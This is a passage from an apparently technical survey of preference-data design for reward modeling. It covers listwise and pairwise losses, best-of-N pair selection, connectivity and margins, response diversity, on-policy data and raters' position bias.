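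The lambda loss uses information that a ranking leaves out. Liu, Qin and colleagues point out that three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same ranking as three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The lambda loss treats these cases very differently, while the other two losses treat them the same. Its success is therefore partly a reason to collect scores. The team also tested it on sets of three responses that people had ranked without scoring, and it again came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for the pairwise loss and 23.5% for the likelihood loss. But there were only 155 test prompts, so the gap between one loss and the next is about three prompts.

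Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, made a cleaner comparison, though with robots instead of text. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked sets of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. The researchers trained reward models on such rankings, either using the full likelihood or splitting each ranking into all its pairs, then trained the robot on the learned reward. They ran every combination five times from different random starting points. The table gives the average success rates, with the full likelihood first and splitting second.

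| Task | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons. The researchers emphasize the last one, where the full likelihood did better by 19 points. This is weak evidence, because the p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.405 when they corrected for the number of comparisons. The results varied so much between runs that the experiment could have missed a sizable difference in either direction. With four-image rankings and the full likelihood, for example, the robot's success at closing the door ranged from 0% to 100%. Larger sets didn't clearly help either. Reward models trained on the same number of choices between just two images led to success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks.

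Katkuri and colleagues also describe a 2025 theoretical study by Lee, Yi and Oh. It found that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed under the Plackett–Luce model, but that splitting ran faster and performed better in practice on the same rankings.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) report the best recent result for listwise training in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They had five language models answer each prompt and ranked the answers with a reward model. They trained other models on these rankings with the likelihood and pairwise versions of DPO, and measured how well each trained model's probabilities reproduced the order. On a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.113 for the likelihood version and 0.100 for the pairwise version. On two other models, the likelihood version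 was ahead by only 0.005.

Both methods trained for the same number of steps. If each step contained the same number of examples for both, the likelihood version saw five ranked responses for every two the pairwise version saw, which could account for the whole difference.

Haldar and colleagues obtained much larger gains by replacing the Plackett–Luce likelihood with a different loss. It trains the policy to separate higher-ranked responses from lower-ranked ones and gives more weight to comparisons between distant ranks. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, an AI judge preferred the result to the untrained model's answers 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the Plackett–Luce version of DPO. As with the lambda loss, how the method weighted the comparisons seems to have mattered more than whether it handled the ranking as a whole.

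### When rankings form a cycle

Haldar and colleagues mention ties and cycles as difficulties for ranked training, but their data contained neither. They kept only rankings in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores, and an order based on a single score per response can't be circular. Combined preferences from several raters can be circular even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

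No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. Both the full likelihood and splitting give all three responses the same reward, as they would if every rater had been indifferent. The trained policy would keep producing A, B and C in the same proportions as the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* discusses an alternative that uses the majorities directly to select a probability distribution over responses, called a maximal lottery. Here it would give each response a probability of one third. If one response beats all the others by majority, that response receives all the probability.

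A single AI rater can also produce cycles when developers query it repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes this to the model having several orderings, each internally consistent, and using different ones in different interactions. Developers can recover these orderings by fitting a mixture model to the combined comparisons. If they ask such a rater for only one ranking per prompt, they will get a consistent order each time and see no sign of the other orderings.

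## Choosing a training pair from a larger pool

In best-of-N pair construction, a judge's favorite from a pool of N responses becomes the chosen response, and one of the others becomes the rejected response. Developers pick the rejected response at random in the *best-against-random* variant and use the judge's least favorite in the *best-against-worst* variant. With N = 2, both variants are the same as an ordinary choice between two responses.

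The judge is usually a reward model or a language model, because it has to assess the whole pool. In the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. Developers often make training pairs from it by matching the top-rated response to each prompt with a random one of the other three.

### West-of-N

Pace and colleagues trained their preference model on half of a set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used it to select best-against-worst pairs from new summaries written by the policy. They trained the final reward model on equal parts human and selected pairs. The table shows how often each reward model matched human choices on new comparisons, and how often an AI judge preferred the reward model's top-scoring summary out of 64 to a single summary from the policy.

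| Training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of its favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary pairs (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Across the team's experiments, training on best-against-worst pairs raised accuracy by up to about 2.3%. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that doubling the human data raised it by about 1%. Ordinary pairs from the same policy slightly lowered accuracy, so fresh samples alone can't explain the improvement.

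Selection helps partly because it reduces labeling mistakes. The preference model was right about 72.5% of the time on human comparisons, and two random summaries from one policy are often hard to tell apart. If a judge's errors are independent of quality, are normally distributed, and vary as much as quality does, it will correctly label 75% of random pairs, but more than 99% of pairs made from the responses it ranks best and worst out of 64. When Pace and colleagues had GPT-4 check their selected pairs, the labels also became more accurate as N grew.

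If the judge's errors in this example come from a preference for long answers, the chosen response will typically exceed the rejected one by as many standard deviations in length as in quality. These pairs don't separate the effect of length from that of quality, so the reward model can learn to reward length even when the labels are correct.

Pace and colleagues also prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, the best-against-worst label from a very large pool is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, that is at least 80%. The condition is demanding because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the model badly misjudges. The team looked for a resulting decline in performance and found none up to N = 64.

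### What reward the pairs teach

A reward model trained on selected pairs learns from how often each response ends up chosen or rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the Bradley–Terry loss recovers from such data. They start with a process that draws the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response independently from another, p₋. Among training pairs that contain both A and B, the odds that A is the chosen one are

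$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model sets these odds equal to e^(r(A) − r(B)). The two expressions match exactly if the reward of each response is log(p₊/p₋) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, the same researchers apply this result to best-of-N pairs. The chosen response is the best of a pool of N. To keep the two draws independent, the researchers first assume that the rejected response is a new sample from the base distribution, the one that generated the pool. The learned reward is then

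$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

To see what this means, let F be the share of base responses that are no better than y, and F⁻ the share that are strictly worse. All N samples are no better than y with probability F^N, and all are strictly worse with probability (F⁻)^N. Ignoring ties, y is therefore the best of the pool with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. The base probability of y is F − F⁻, and dividing one by the other gives

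$$\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} F^{\,N-1-j}\,(F^-)^{\,j}$$

F and F⁻ are both higher for a better response, so their sum is too. The learned reward therefore ranks the responses in their true order for any N.

Its scale does depend on N. A language model rarely gives a single long response much probability, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and the sum is close to N·F^(N−1). In the continuous case, where they are exactly equal, the margin between a response at percentile F and another at percentile F′ is

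$$r(y) - r(y') = (N-1)\log\frac{F}{F'}$$

For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, log(0.9/0.5) is 0.59, so the margin is 0.59 for N = 2, 1.76 for N = 4 and 4.11 for N = 8. The table converts this margin and two others into the preferences the reward model would imply. The percentages come from the theorem; the researchers didn't measure them.

| Responses compared | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
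|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile over 50th | 64% | 85% | 98% |
| 99th percentile over 90th | 52% | 57% | 66% |
| 10th percentile over 5th | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Within each row, the responses stay the same and only the pool size changes. Each percentage is how often the better response is the chosen one among training pairs that contain both responses. This differs from the rate at which the judge prefers the better response, which would be 100% for a judge that makes no errors. A developer who reads the first row as a measure of how strongly people prefer one response to another would draw three different conclusions from the same opinions.

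The reward also separates bad responses much more sharply than good ones. At N = 8, it scores a response at the 10th percentile as almost certainly better than one at the 5th, but gives a response at the 99th only a modest advantage over one at the 90th. Policy training pushes responses toward the top of the range, where this reward is flattest.

Best-against-worst pairs don't have this imbalance. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate pool of N, the margin in the continuous case becomes N − 1 times the difference in log(F/(1 − F)) between the two responses, which is symmetric between the top and bottom of the range. The probability of preferring the 99th percentile to the 90th is then 92% at N = 2 and 99.9% at N = 4.

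Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-N sampling gives essentially the same distribution of responses as RLHF would after an order-preserving change to the reward. The log-ratio reward above is an example of such a reward. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by the best-of-N ratio, which gives exactly the best-of-N distribution.

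### When both responses come from the same pool

In practice, developers take the rejected response from the pool they have already generated, so the two draws aren't independent. If the rejected response were instead a fresh sample from the base distribution, it would be better than the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), or 33% at N = 2 and 11% at N = 8. It would still be labeled as rejected, so A would sometimes be chosen over B and B sometimes over A, which keeps the margins finite. Within one pool, an error-free judge always puts the better response first, so these reversals don't occur.

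The reward model then has to match a preference of 100% for every pair. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of exactly 100% only if the margin is infinite, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the margins. In practice, the margins stop growing because the networks are limited and developers end the training. The scale of the reward therefore depends partly on those limits.

However, the practical versions approach the independent ones as the pool grows. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* proves this for rewards with a fixed maximum size. The average squared difference between the margins is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-against-random pairs, and at most a constant times ρ^N, where ρ is less than 1, for best-against-worst pairs.

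The second bound hardly falls over realistic pool sizes, although it looks much stronger. This is because ρ depends on how likely the policy is to produce its single best and single worst responses. If either has a probability of 1 in 1,000, ρ is at least 0.999, and ρ^64 is at least about 0.94.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mismatch mainly affects the predicted probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that followed the model and others that didn't, and designed both so that training should recover the same scores. With 131,072 pairs, the learned scores were close to the target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points when the model fitted and 6.6 when it didn't.

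### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

Wide margins make a reward easier to learn from limited data. If the true margin between two responses is 4, an error of 1 in the estimate leaves them in the right order, but the same error could easily reverse a margin of 0.5. A larger N widens every margin. Developers can also widen particular margins by reshaping the base distribution.

But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons in the data. The table shows the share of training pairs in which both responses fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles of quality. These figures are calculated for an error-free judge in the continuous case.

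| Pool size (N) | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

The best and worst responses in a pool are both in the middle half only if every response in the pool is, which is why the last column falls so quickly. A reward model trained on such pairs has to generalize from comparisons between extreme responses to rank average ones.

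Connectivity measures how much this matters for a given test. It compares how much two reward functions' margins differ on the training comparisons with how much they differ on the test comparisons. Specifically, it is the lowest ratio of squared training difference to squared test difference among any two reward functions whose margins differ on the test. If two reward functions give the same margins on every training pair but different margins on the test, connectivity is zero and no amount of training data can distinguish them.

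A small set of possible responses can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between each pair that the data compare. As N grows, pairing the best response with an independent sample produces a star with the best response at the center. Pairing the best response with the worst leaves only a single line between those two. The star retains some information about the other responses because each is still compared with the best one, while the single line gives no information about the responses in between.

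*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* combines both effects in an accuracy guarantee with an error term proportional to 1/(N²λ), where λ is connectivity. A larger pool therefore helps only until the loss of connectivity outweighs the factor of N². The theory doesn't determine how fast connectivity falls, because the lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with N while the upper bounds contain terms that don't shrink. The researchers did measure lower connectivity at larger N in both synthetic and real data.

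Earlier experiments by Pukdee and colleagues suggest that margin and connectivity both matter outside this setting. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and reached 78.4% accuracy. Models trained on two safety-related datasets had wider margins but much lower connectivity, and reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on UltraFeedback had the widest margins, the second-highest connectivity and the best accuracy, 82.2%. With only four datasets, it isn't possible to separate these effects from the advantage of training on prompts similar to the test prompts.

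### Does the best pool size depend on the amount of data?

If this trade-off holds, large pools should do best with few training pairs and small pools with many. The researchers first tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, each used as both a prompt and a possible response. They defined the true reward with a small neural network and sampled the rejected response independently. With few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs its lead over N = 8 reached 10 percentage points.

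This world is tiny, though, with only 16 prompts and 16 responses to each. That allows 1,920 different comparisons, so 8,192 pairs would cover each about four times on average, and 131,072 pairs about 68 times. No dataset of language-model responses covers the possible comparisons nearly as thoroughly.

A more realistic test used UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, selected the pairs and supplied the correct answers for the test. The new reward model was a frozen Llama model with one trainable layer on top. Larger N again gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With best-against-random selection, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. However, N = 2 required 16,384 generated responses in total, half the 32,768 required at N = 16.

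With more data, small pools caught up with large ones but never overtook them. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less here because this test, unlike the synthetic one, doesn't weight all possible comparisons equally. There may also have been too little data for small pools to pull ahead. Best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs when data were scarce, and about equally well when they were plentiful.

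*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate check with pools of 30 responses, each from a different model. A large Qwen model scored the responses, and the researchers trained reward models on pairs selected in several ways. They measured improvement over an untrained starting point on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and treated differences of less than 2 points as insignificant.

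Training on random pairs, with the judge choosing the winner, raised the score by 27.8 points. Pairing the best of four random responses with one of the other three raised it by 28.7 points, which is no clear improvement. Pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses raised it by 31.8 points, but the judge had to score 30 responses per prompt instead of two.

The team achieved at least as large an improvement with less judging. They trained a model to predict the quality of each response and how uncertain that prediction was, then asked the judge about only the two responses that might differ most in quality. This raised the score by 33.9 points. A simpler method used no judge and always chose a large Qwen model's response over a small one's, but it raised the score by only 10.0 points. A reliable gap in quality was evidently not enough when every pair compared the same two models.

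### How large should the pool be?

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* recommends a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are plentiful, so that the resources saved can be used for more pairs. The results on UltraFeedback fit this advice if one selection counts as one label, however many responses the judge considers.

That assumption is doubtful for people reading text. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise comparisons. The paper's upper bound of log₂ N comparisons, or four for a pool of 16, is actually the number of rounds. Building 2,048 pairs at N = 16 this way would take 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as building 8,192 pairs at N = 2. If raters saw all 16 responses at once, they would still have to read twice as many responses in total as at N = 2.

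Larger pools therefore make the most sense when a rater can quickly pick out the best response, as with some images, or when an automatic judge is cheap to run and prompts are hard to obtain. If human reading time is scarce, the same experiment supports using N = 2.

The theory also assumes that the judge makes no errors, as does the UltraFeedback test, which uses the same reward model to select the pairs and grade the results. Real judges make errors, which could make the best pool size larger or smaller. Pace and colleagues benefited from large pools because wider gaps between paired responses made their imperfect labels more reliable. But in a larger pool, a judge with a consistent bias would find more extreme examples of whatever it mistakenly likes. Neither the theory nor the test covers policies trained on the learned rewards, so the resulting advice concerns how accurately a reward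 model orders responses. A policy is also affected by the size of the reward margins.

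## What makes a candidate set diverse, and when diversity helps

A large pool of responses gives the designer little to choose from if they are all alike. But responses that are alike in one way can differ in another, and a reward model learns from comparisons only about how they differ.

### Four kinds of diversity

Suppose the prompt is "What is 15% of 80?" and a model gives four answers:

- A: "10% of 80 is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer is 12."
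- B: "0.15 × 80 = 12."
- C: "80 × 15 = 1,200, and 1,200 ÷ 100 = 12."
- D: "It's the same as 80% of 15, which is 12."

This set is diverse in *content or approach*, because each answer uses a different method. It is much more uniform in *quality*, because every answer is correct. A rater who values clear explanations might pick A, while one who only wants the right number would have to choose at random. The reward model can't learn to prefer correct answers from either choice.

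Replacing D with "0.15 × 80 = 14" makes the set diverse in quality, although the new answer is worded almost identically to B. Replacing D with "Multiply 80 by 0.15 and you get 12" only adds a new wording of B.

Responses can also differ in *source*. The designer can draw them from several models, several saved versions (checkpoints) of one model, or one model at several temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Different sources don't guarantee any other kind of diversity, since four models could all answer "0.15 × 80 = 12".

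### Too similar or too different

When two responses are almost equally good, the rater's choice is close to a coin toss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated how often a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick the better of two random responses, assuming normally distributed rewards. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1, the rater is right 67.5% of the time. At a standard deviation of 2 this rises to 77.8%, and at 3.2 to 84.3%. (The paper attaches these figures to the spread of individual rewards, but they fit the spread of the margins.)

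Public datasets may contain many pairs of responses that are hard to choose between. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check the recorded choices in five public datasets. In four, the model agreed with only 70–80% of the choices. The team suggests that some choices were arbitrary or involved near-identical responses. The fifth, which contains only code, was more consistent, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot. The reward model also makes mistakes, so not all the disagreements are labeling errors.

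Very different responses, such as the best and worst of a large pool, also make it hard to tell why a rater chose one over the other. If the chosen response is longer and neater as well as better, the pair doesn't show which feature mattered to the rater. Sets drawn from several models are prone to this problem because each model has its own style.

Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses in a simulation, from very poor ones to ones nearly as good as the best. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity consistently came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. In another simulation, they chose rejected responses to raise connectivity, which improved accuracy only when the margins were already large. The simulations show that extreme pairs cover the possible comparisons badly. They don't test whether a reward model would learn the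 wrong cue, because they had no surface features such as length or formatting.

### How far apart should a pair be?

Some researchers recommend closely matched pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, treat a comparison as most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. In their simulation of 100 items, the best method kept choosing such pairs based on the results so far, and used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit did better only after more than 17,500 comparisons.

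This recommendation and the case for wider gaps apply to different estimation problems, although they seem to contradict each other. In the simulation, every item had its own unknown score and appeared in dozens of comparisons, so errors averaged out. In preference data for language models, a response usually appears in only one comparison, and the reward model has to learn from features that many responses share.

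The difference can be calculated for Bradley–Terry raters. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the better response. If the two scores are separate unknowns, the information one comparison gives about the gap between them is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. If the responses instead differ by an amount d on a single shared feature, the information about that feature's weight is d²p(1 − p). When d is zero, the comparisons give no information about the weight, however many the developers collect. The table shows both quantities as a percentage of their maximum.

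| Margin | Rater picks the better response | Information about separate scores | Information about a shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31% | 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 3% | 38% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.1% | 5% |

The best pairs for learning a shared weight are those on which raters usually agree but sometimes don't. Real responses differ on many features at once, which is a reason to prefer pairs that differ mainly in the feature of interest.

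Margins and coverage also help explain Pukdee and colleagues' results from four public datasets. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. UltraFeedback's average margin was only 7% wider, but its connectivity to the test set was about ten times as high.

The two measures don't predict every result. HH-RLHF, which also emphasizes safety, had slightly wider margins than PKU-SafeRLHF and almost four times its connectivity, but training on it did not give higher accuracy. Connectivity also depends on the test, because data about harmful requests may cover other harmful requests well but general questions badly.

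### Adding responses between good and bad

The designer can also change how many responses fall at each quality level by changing the model that generates them or filtering its output. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* recommends adding responses that fall in quality between the ones the reward model most needs to tell apart. For safety, these might be mediocre answers that are better than a harmful one but worse than an acceptable one.

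This follows from the margin formula for best-of-N pairs with an independently sampled rejected response, (N − 1) log(F/F′). Here F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the acceptable response, and F′ is the same share for the harmful response. Adding responses that rank between the two raises F without raising F′, so the acceptable response is the best of its pool more often, but the harmful one is not. The table shows examples for N = 4.

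| Share no better than the harmful response | Share between the two | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

The last row shows why adding bad responses isn't enough. If they are worse than the harmful response, they raise both F and F′, and the margin shrinks even though the share in between stays at 20%.

The researchers tested the idea on safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and general prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they chose a band of quality covering 30% of the responses and changed how often it was sampled, which raised its share to about 68% or lowered it to about 8%. For each version, they built 512 best-against-random pairs with N = 4 and trained a reward model on them.

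On the safety data, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement. Removing them reduced accuracy, and adding top-scoring responses reduced it substantially. This fits the principle if the model's low-scoring responses were mostly mediocre rather than dangerous.

Adding top-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on the mathematics data, while removing middling ones improved it. The removal helped because the generating model was already strong. Its typical response scored about 25, the same as the average correct answer in the test, while the average incorrect answer scored about 15. Removing responses near 25 therefore left a larger share between 15 and 25, the range that mattered for the test.

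The evidence for general prompts is weaker. Adding responses in several score bands from the lower middle to the top reduced accuracy, and removing responses from the same region improved it. The researchers conclude that responses should be spread across the score range instead of concentrated in one part, but the score distributions of the best and worst versions differed only slightly.

In the mathematics test, the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final number matched the known answer. The reward model that scored the responses often put wrong solutions above right ones, so the researchers kept only the pairs in which the right solution scored at least 2 points higher. This left out the most convincing wrong answers, which are the most important ones for a reward model to identify. All three tests also used only 512 pairs, and wide margins help most when data is that limited.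 A designer with far more data might see a smaller benefit.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

If responses to one prompt are too similar, raters could compare answers to different prompts instead. A reward model can score any prompt and response, so the Bradley–Terry loss works unchanged on these comparisons. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024 with responses from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In place of human raters, a separate reward model with simulated errors supplied 40,000 comparisons for each experiment.

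Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts generally picked better responses from a pool of 500 than those trained on comparisons within prompts. To find out why, researchers scored ten responses to each prompt, then built one dataset that paired the two middle-ranked responses and another that paired the best with the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. It made much less difference with the best and worst responses. Random pairs had about the same average gap in reward as the middle-ranked pairs, so the responses paired in ordinary preference data may often be too similar in quality.

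However, part of each of these wider gaps comes from differences between the prompts. If average quality varies as much between prompts as response quality varies within a prompt, comparing responses across prompts makes the standard deviation of the margin 41% larger, but half of the margin's variance then comes from the prompts. The policy can't use that half because it can't choose its prompts.

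The simulated rater also had an easier task than a person would, because it could score a recipe and an apology on the same scale. A person asked which is better might reasonably say that the question makes no sense. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wider quality gaps help than that people should compare answers to different questions. The 2026 experiments with different quality bands instead looked for useful gaps between responses to the same prompt.

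### Responses that share a beginning

Another way to control what differs within a pair is to have responses branch from a shared beginning. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared this tree design with the usual one, in which a model writes every response independently. In the tree design, the model writes an opening, continues it in more than one way, and then branches again from those continuations. Two responses from the same tree may be identical up to some sentence, so the comparison concerns only what follows.

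The team collected about 20,000 pairs of each type for conversation, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, and used GPT-4 to rate them. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 preferred the policy from the tree data 74% of the time for conversation, 63% for mathematics and 58% for summaries. Because GPT-4 both labeled the data and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the same improvement.

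The shared text probably isn't the whole explanation. It made up only about 14% of a response on average, since the pairs were random and many branched early. The team's theory is that a reward model scores an unfamiliar response by connecting it to similar ones in the data, and that branching responses create more of these connections. The theory predicts that trees will do better when the task is varied and labels are scarce, and that independent responses will otherwise do equally well or better.

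The design may also save reading time. Without their shared opening, the tree responses were about 21% shorter on average than the independent ones. Part of that difference remained even with the opening included, and there was almost no saving for summaries.

### Why old responses become less useful

A reward model also has to stay accurate as training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses may not be enough for this.

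For example, suppose answers improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse. The starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only represent a straight-line relationship. It will correctly learn that longer is better in that range. The policy will then write longer and longer answers, and the reward will keep rising after quality starts to fall. More comparisons of answers between 50 and 150 words would only estimate the same line more precisely. Large networks are far more flexible than a straight line, but they still only approximate people's preferences, and training makes the approximation most accurate for answers like those in the training data.

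Ackermann and colleagues address this by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. For each of the two responses in a comparison, they divide the current policy's probability of writing it by the starting model's, then multiply the two ratios to get the weight. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each response, the comparison gets a weight of nine. They periodically update the weights and retrain the reward model. This gave better summaries and chatbot answers than standard RLHF or DPO without any new labels.

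However, the method can't create missing comparisons. If no answer in the dataset is longer than 200 words, reweighting can't show that quality falls beyond that length. The weights can also become extreme once the policy has changed a lot, and then a few comparisons determine most of the reward.

### Collecting comparisons during training

Online data collection avoids this problem by gathering new comparisons as the policy changes, while offline collection uses only comparisons of the starting model's responses. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment, which gave both methods 60,000 labels, the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

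The paper is inconsistent about the size of the benefit. The 71% preference for the online policy's Reddit summaries comes from its introduction, but its results table gives 64%. The table gives 65% for news articles. On the style tasks, the online policy won 50% of the time for positive sentiment and 52% for vivid description.

Results also varied a lot between training runs. In the same table, an online policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 labels 60% of the time on Reddit posts, even though more data should not have made it worse. A result of 64% from one pair of training runs is therefore only moderate evidence, though the similar result for news articles strengthens it.

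Online collection was also difficult to run. Data collection, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in one could stop the others. By the time the contractor had identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers could already have affected the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues instead recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model and then the policy, and repeating the process with responses from the new policy. This leaves time to check the labels before training on them.

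### When a model's own responses are not enough

Recent studies of DPO mostly support using the model's own responses. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own responses, which improved it in 10 of 14 test settings. With responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The researchers conclude that the origin of the responses matters, not their quality. In support of this, aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. But aya-3B's responses may still have been worse than EuroLLM-9B's, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out quality as a cause.

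The exception is models that don't yet write good responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, using either each model's own responses or existing ones from UltraFeedback. The same automatic rater labeled both. The table shows each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers after one round of training.

| Model | Before training | Existing responses | Own responses |
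|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama, which started with the highest win rate, gained three times as much from its own responses as from the existing ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the existing ones. After that first round, however, Zephyr's own responses became more useful. A second round with them raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% with the existing responses.

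The researchers propose that a model first needs diverse examples to learn what raters prefer, and later needs high-quality examples to refine what it already does. If none of a weak model's samples are good, even a perfect rater can only choose the least bad one. A stronger model's samples include good responses, and comparing them targets choices the model actually makes. The researchers also propose a test for when to switch from existing responses to the model's own, based on which are closer to the kind of text raters favor. Phi-2 had not reached that point after one round. A second round with existing responses raised its win rate slightly, while one with its own responses lowered it.

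## Position effects: where a response appears

Once developers have chosen the responses, they still have to show one of them first. A rater who compares two responses may favor the first or the second regardless of what they contain. In a longer list, the rater may favor the first slot, the last or one in between. These are position effects. Developers can separate them from effects of content by showing the same responses in a different order. A preference for content moves with the response, while a position effect stays with the slot. (An earlier response can also change how the rater judges a later one, but that depends on what the earlier one contains.)

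### A constant added to the margin

The simplest model adds a constant, b, to the margin of whichever response comes first:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + b\big) & \text{if A comes first} \\ \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - b\big) & \text{if A comes second} \end{cases}$$

A positive b favors the first response, and a negative b favors the second. Statisticians have used this kind of model since the 1970s, and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

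Suppose A has a true margin of 0.5 over B, so an unbiased rater would pick A 62% of the time. If the bias toward the first response, b, is 0.4, the rater picks A 71% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. If developers randomize the order but ignore it when training the reward model, A is picked 61.8% of the time on average, and the model learns a margin of 0.48. If b is 2, the rater picks A 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. The average falls to 55%, and the learned margin is only 0.21.

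Randomizing the order of responses removes the systematic bias toward one response but shrinks the differences between learned rewards. The position effect helps the better response half the time and hurts it the other half, which makes the rater look less decisive.

The flattening is also uneven. Suppose b is 2, A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. The reward model would learn a margin of 0.45 from each pair, which puts A ahead of C by 0.90. But direct comparisons of A and C imply a margin of 1.05, so no set of three scores fits all the data. Cai and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model is therefore generally wrong for averages over both orders.

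### When one source usually comes second

Position effects distort learned rewards more when the order of the responses depends on their source. Suppose a dataset compares a stronger model with a weaker one, the stronger model's response always comes second, and raters favor the second response by 0.4. The reward model then learns a true margin of 0.5 as 0.9. If the two models are equally good, it learns a margin of 0.4. Even if the stronger model's response comes second only 80% of the time, the reward model learns a true margin of 0.5 as 0.73.

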